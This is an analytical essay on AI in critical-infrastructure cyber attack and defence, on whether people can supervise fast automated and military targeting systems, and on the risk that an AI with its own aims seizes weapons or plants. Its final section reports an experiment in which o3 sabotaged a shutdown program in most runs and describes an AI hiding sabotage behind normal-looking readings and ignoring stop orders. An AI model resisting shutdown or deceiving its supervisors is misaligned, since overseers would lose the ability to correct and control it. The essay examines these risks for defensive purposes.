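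The operators of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut it down in May 2021 after criminals encrypted the company's business computers. Investigators found no evidence that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. The shutdown lasted about five days, and many petrol stations ran dry. The people who ordered it had good reason to fear that the attack would spread, but a program with the same information might have made the same decision in a second.

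Isolating a plant does less harm if the plant can run without its outside connections. If a program cuts the link between the office and the plant while local controllers keep the pumps running, many more false alarms are tolerable than if it stops the pumps. The program would also have more time to call a person before doing anything drastic.

There is little evidence yet on how well AI defenders cope with AI attackers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments that put both in the same simulated network, which is closer to a real contest than AISI's undefended ranges. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cautions that results for learned defenders still depend on particular scenarios and assumptions about the detectors. A defender that does well on an office network may therefore do badly at a waterworks.

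### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI is getting better at finding unknown flaws in real products. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, gave them real software and hardware to attack. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier, Elite.

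OpenAI nevertheless treats Astra as "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *path to astra* explains that a model can reach that level either by finding flaws in many well-defended critical systems and developing working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A model could therefore qualify by the second route even if it failed Irregular's hardest tests of finding flaws.

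Defenders can use such a model to find the flaws before attackers do, but the flaws still have to be fixed. The manufacturer has to write and test a fix, and the plant has to check that it doesn't upset the process. Installing it may mean stopping equipment that runs day and night. Some plants stop for maintenance once a year, and a refinery unit may run for several years between major shutdowns. Even if AI cuts the time to write a fix from a month to an hour, a plant whose next shutdown is eleven months away may have to wait until then to install it.

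AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that models anyone can download performed like the best private models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't withdraw it. Suppose a fix is ready on the day a private model first finds a flaw, but each plant can install it only at its yearly shutdown. If shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, between about two fifths and two thirds of the plants will still have the flaw when downloadable models can find it too.

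The gap may be wider for industrial attacks. In Frenos' test, the best downloadable model produced workable plans in only 36.2% of attempts. AISI cautions that its result is not a forecast of how soon downloadable models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That is reasonable for an office computer but often impossible for a controller running a chemical process. Plants can still block access to a controller they cannot repair. The NCSC also advises taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. For a pump controller, that can mean disconnecting it from the internet while leaving the pump running.

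### Which side gains

Nobody has measured the overall balance between AI-assisted attack and defence. AISI's tests show that attackers' tools are improving quickly. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. But most of the tests had no defenders, so they provide almost no evidence of how much defenders' tools have improved.

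For the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders at utilities with exposed, outdated equipment, because attackers can adopt a new model in a day, while a utility needs more than a year to replace its controllers. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. A utility that separates its networks, monitors them constantly and can operate manually is much better placed, and may benefit from finding its own flaws early.

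Small utilities are most at risk from an attack that takes hours. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning. A national grid company has staff on duty all night who might notice the attack, but a small waterworks may have only one operator watching the pumps, who isn't trained to recognise an intrusion. The waterworks would therefore benefit more from a shared monitoring service than from a faster program of its own.

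## Whether people can supervise or stop a faster system

A waterworks with one operator on the night shift has a person in charge, but that person may have no real chance to stop an intruder. The chance depends on a few delays:

time to spare = time until the effect is irreversible − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose a faulty controller starts filling a tank that will overflow in 30 minutes. An alarm sounds after 5 minutes, the operator needs 10 minutes to find the cause, and the valve takes 2 minutes to close. That leaves 13 minutes to spare. If the alarm sounds after 20 minutes instead, the valve closes 2 minutes too late, even though the controller is no faster.

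The time to intervene can run out long before any harm occurs. A ballistic missile may take half an hour to reach its target, but its crew can't call it back, so they can stop it only before launch. If a water treatment plant adds the wrong dose of lye, operators can intervene only until the water leaves the plant.

In a hypothetical campaign where software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single reviewer working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each target (86,400 ÷ 1,000). Twenty reviewers working in parallel could spend about 29 minutes on each target, but staffing twenty desks around the clock would take 60 people on eight-hour shifts.

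If a proper check takes 30 minutes, twenty desks staffed around the clock can review 960 proposed strikes a day. If 1,000 arrive each day, 40 are left over. Those 40 wait if every strike needs approval, but they may go ahead unchecked if reviewers can only veto.

Extra reviewers wouldn't help a ship's crew that has 7.5 seconds to respond to a supersonic missile.

### What automation leaves for people

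According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, the debate over human control is mostly about what people ought to do, with little evidence on what they manage to do. Industrial psychologists have studied the latter for decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator of an automated plant mostly watches, but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

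Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than running a process normally, but skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge warned that after years of watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happened. Asking them to write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice if the alarms fail. In Ohio in 2003, grid operators didn't know their alarm system had failed and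 took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Someone who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the tank example, an operator who needed that long would have little or no time left to act.

Bainbridge saw a further problem when people let a computer make decisions because it can weigh more factors than they can. They can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. That judgment can still be useful, because an operator who couldn't calculate the best settings for fifty valves can see that a tank is too full.

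Her argument draws on earlier studies and on examples from plants and cockpits. The paper includes no new experiment, so it doesn't show how often supervision fails. Some of her remedies also assume slow processes in which a person has minutes to think.

### Tests of trust in machine advice

People can rely too much on a machine's advice (automation bias) or reject advice that deserves their trust (algorithm aversion). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both among 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

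In one survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The survey can't confirm this, because it compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through training.

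*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives a reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no such reason earlier, which was partly why they surveyed the public. In May 2025, the three researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

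Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. They received advice that was right or wrong at random. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which all the identifying features were at least partly visible.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
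|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which participants followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials that the study counts as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. They are about twice the rates in the second row because the second-row rates appear to be shares of all easier trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct.

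The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably misleading. If the advice was correct in about half of the 516 cadet trials, the 229 counted as rejections would mean cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes many trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right and there was no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

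The result on wrong advice is more useful but also has limits. The public's practice scores were barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept help. Adjusting for practice scores only partly solves this problem. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited took part, and those who did earned a small course bonus. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became much more familiar in that time.

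The test measured only whether people acted on bad advice, so it couldn't detect the mistake made in Ohio, where people failed to act because a system gave no warning. The median cadet also finished the survey in 12 minutes. The study shows that trained people can resist bad advice in a short, safe test, but not how they would do after hundreds of targets in a day, with a commander pressing them to finish the list.

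### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. An adult reading at an ordinary pace of about 175 to 300 words a minute can read roughly 60 to 100 words in that time.

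The Israeli military disputes the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept, citing later reporting by The Washington Post.

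Both could be true, since a commander who accepts weak evidence may also allow quick reviews. The officer's testimony is specific, but outsiders can't check it. Records of when each reviewer opened a file and which evidence they looked at would be far better evidence.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues from the Lavender reports that an army loses much of the benefit of a machine if reviewers repeat its work, but if they don't, the review may add delay without adding safety. The article compares this with a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them.

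But a reviewer can often check a proposal without repeating the search behind it. Software might search millions of records to propose a building as a target, while an officer needs only a recent photograph to see that there is a playground there. A check like this could have caught the error at Minab. It would help much less in judging whether a program had correctly linked a man to an armed group from his phone records.

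At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The arithmetic of review supports their concern, but their testimony is expert opinion and doesn't measure how well reviewers perform.

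A week later, Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials. The lawmakers feared that the Pentagon had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and that this might have led to faulty operations.

US law gives little guidance on how much review is enough. ARI, a campaign group, argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law doesn't clearly prevent AI weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. The U.S. Senate received a bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, in June.

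It is also unclear whether the Pentagon still requires that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January memo "apparently" removed this requirement, which comes from Directive 3000.09. But in May the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His answer suggests that he still considered it to be in force.

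### What better supervision costs

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that take only seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the process at all. In chemical plants, safety instrumented systems provide this automatic response. Where events move more slowly, people have more choice about how to supervise a machine.

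People can set limits in advance on where a weapon may attack, how long it may operate or how much of a chemical a pump may add. Writing good limits may take hours, but a computer can check a command against them in a tiny fraction of a second. Interceptors in orbit would need such limits because Michael hopes they will hit hypersonic missiles within 90 seconds of launch. Circumstances may change after people set the limits. If permission expires after six hours, someone has to look again, but the system must pause if nobody is available to renew it.

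A commander can also limit the machine's pace. If twenty reviewers each need half an hour per target, the commander could restrict the software to 40 proposals an hour. Bainbridge made a similar recommendation for plants where people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, saying that the computer should decide at a rate, and by methods, that operators can follow, even if this is less efficient.

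Slowing down only the irreversible actions delays fewer commands and takes less staff time. Suppose an AI system at a utility issues 1,000 commands a day, and 50 of them would be hard to undo. Reviewing those 50 for half an hour each takes 25 hours of staff time, or about three full shifts, while the other 950 go through at once. Sorting the commands is the difficult part. An operator can close a single circuit breaker again, but opening dozens of breakers together might black out a city, so the sorting rule has to consider commands in combination.

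This method helps less with air strikes, because every strike is irreversible. Commanders would have to sort targets by how soon the chance to strike will disappear, and give mobile launchers shorter reviews than factories.

Independent checks can catch errors that the first reviewer misses. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, four remain. A second, equally good reviewer would reduce that to about one, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same outdated record, the second may catch none of the remaining errors. Two reviewers working at the same time add little delay but double the labour. If they work in sequence, the second review would add another 29 minutes per target in the earlier example.

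Independent checks should also include testing before a system enters service, which may delay it by months without slowing its decisions afterwards. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess risks to civilians. With less testing, reviewers have to catch more of a system's faults during operations, when they have the least time.

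Practicing manual operation can save minutes in an emergency, though it reduces efficiency somewhat on ordinary days. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. If an AI controller cut steam use by 40%, as its maker claims at Yokkaichi, running the process by hand for half an hour of each eight-hour shift, or about 6% of the time, would reduce the saving to about 37.5%.

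Simulator designers can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies rather than specific responses. She also argued that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience with real trouble.

The last proposal would have people command by intent instead of approving each act. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or judgment at UN talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that "meaningful human control" is too restrictive for armies because it assumes machines with little autonomy and officers who manage them closely.

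Another proposed approach is mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Applied to machines, this would add almost no delay during a fight, but staff would need time beforehand to write the instructions and test how the machine interprets them.

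Mission command depends on trust and a shared understanding of the task. A lieutenant ordered to clear a road will usually understand that this doesn't include destroying an ambulance, and can also question or refuse an order. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. For now, mission command with machines is better suited to jobs such as searching for mines than to choosing which people to attack. If commanders have to spell out every exception, they are again setting limits in advance.

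### An AI with aims of its own

These methods work best on a machine that makes mistakes but doesn't try to avoid correction. A more alarming argument is that an AI system pursuing aims of its own could use weapons or infrastructure before people could stop it. The argument needs four premises:

1. **Access:** The system can send commands to dangerous equipment, or get people to operate it.
2. **Competence:** It knows which commands would serve its aims and can carry out a plan despite setbacks.
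3. **Motive:** Its aims lead it to act against the wishes of the people in charge.
4. **Speed:** It can cause an irreversible effect before people notice, understand and act.

The four premises aren't independent. A system that is good at breaking into networks can gain access that nobody gave it, then hide its actions so that people take longer to notice. If each premise had a one-in-ten chance of being true, all four would therefore hold together more often than the one in 10,000 cases expected if they were independent.

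Separate circuits are the best defence against unwanted access. An AI system can't send a command to a relief valve held shut by a spring, or change a safety controller that has no connection to any network the AI can reach. A firewall gives weaker protection, as Booz Allen's laboratory test showed. A drone could have an arming switch that a soldier must close by hand, but the switch would protect people only until launch.

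Staff can also give an AI system access without meaning to. A system with no connection to nuclear missiles might still send false warnings to the officers who advise a president. Test data accidentally caused such warnings in 1979, and the officers' direct contact with the radar and satellite stations mattered as much then as any barrier around the launch controls.

AI systems have quickly become better at breaking into networks, but a system would also need to know how a particular plant works. It would need fuel, ammunition and repairs to keep fighting. People still do most of the work of providing these and could refuse, unless the system deceived them or an army had automated its supply lines too.

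Evidence about why a model might resist being stopped is the hardest to interpret. In 2025, the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a program would shut down its computer before it finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. That number fell to 7 when Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can resist being stopped while pursuing an ordinary task, perhaps because training rewarded it for finishing, but not that the model had a lasting wish to survive or gain power. o3 is also several generations old now.

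An AI system could be dangerous without hating people. If its instructions reward it for destroying targets and a commander's stop order would prevent it from destroying more, it could improve its score by ignoring the order. This requires a poorly chosen goal and a way around the order. Engineers can reduce the danger by putting the stop control outside the system's reach, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation.

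Whether a system acts too fast for people to intervene depends heavily on the equipment it controls. A command can open a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, but crews can close it again by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. A wrong chemical dose at a waterworks may take a day to reach customers. Armed drones already close to their targets leave far less time, and nobody can undo a strike.

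A slow system could also defeat its supervisors if it stayed hidden. Suppose it spent three months weakening a plant's protections while the control-room screens showed normal readings. Supervisors would have a long time to act before the effect became irreversible, but they would also take a long time to notice it. Gauges on the equipment can expose the deception if someone walks around and reads them, which takes a few staff hours a day and doesn't slow the plant.

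Stopping the AI itself may be harder than disconnecting it. A waterworks can't switch off a model that runs in a distant data centre, but staff can unplug the connection and run the pumps by hand. However, disconnecting a weapon may not stop it. A drone that continues its attack after losing its radio link is useful against jamming, but a commander can't call it off once the link is cut.

The argument is therefore weakest for plants with separate safety systems and trained crews, and strongest for large numbers of armed drones that receive their orders and software updates over a network. If those drones have no manual arming switch, an AI system that gained control of the network might do irreversible harm within minutes. A simple timer on each drone, not connected to the main computer, could disarm the explosive after 20 minutes. The timer wouldn't slow any attack that finished within that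 time, and it would still work if every command had failed.
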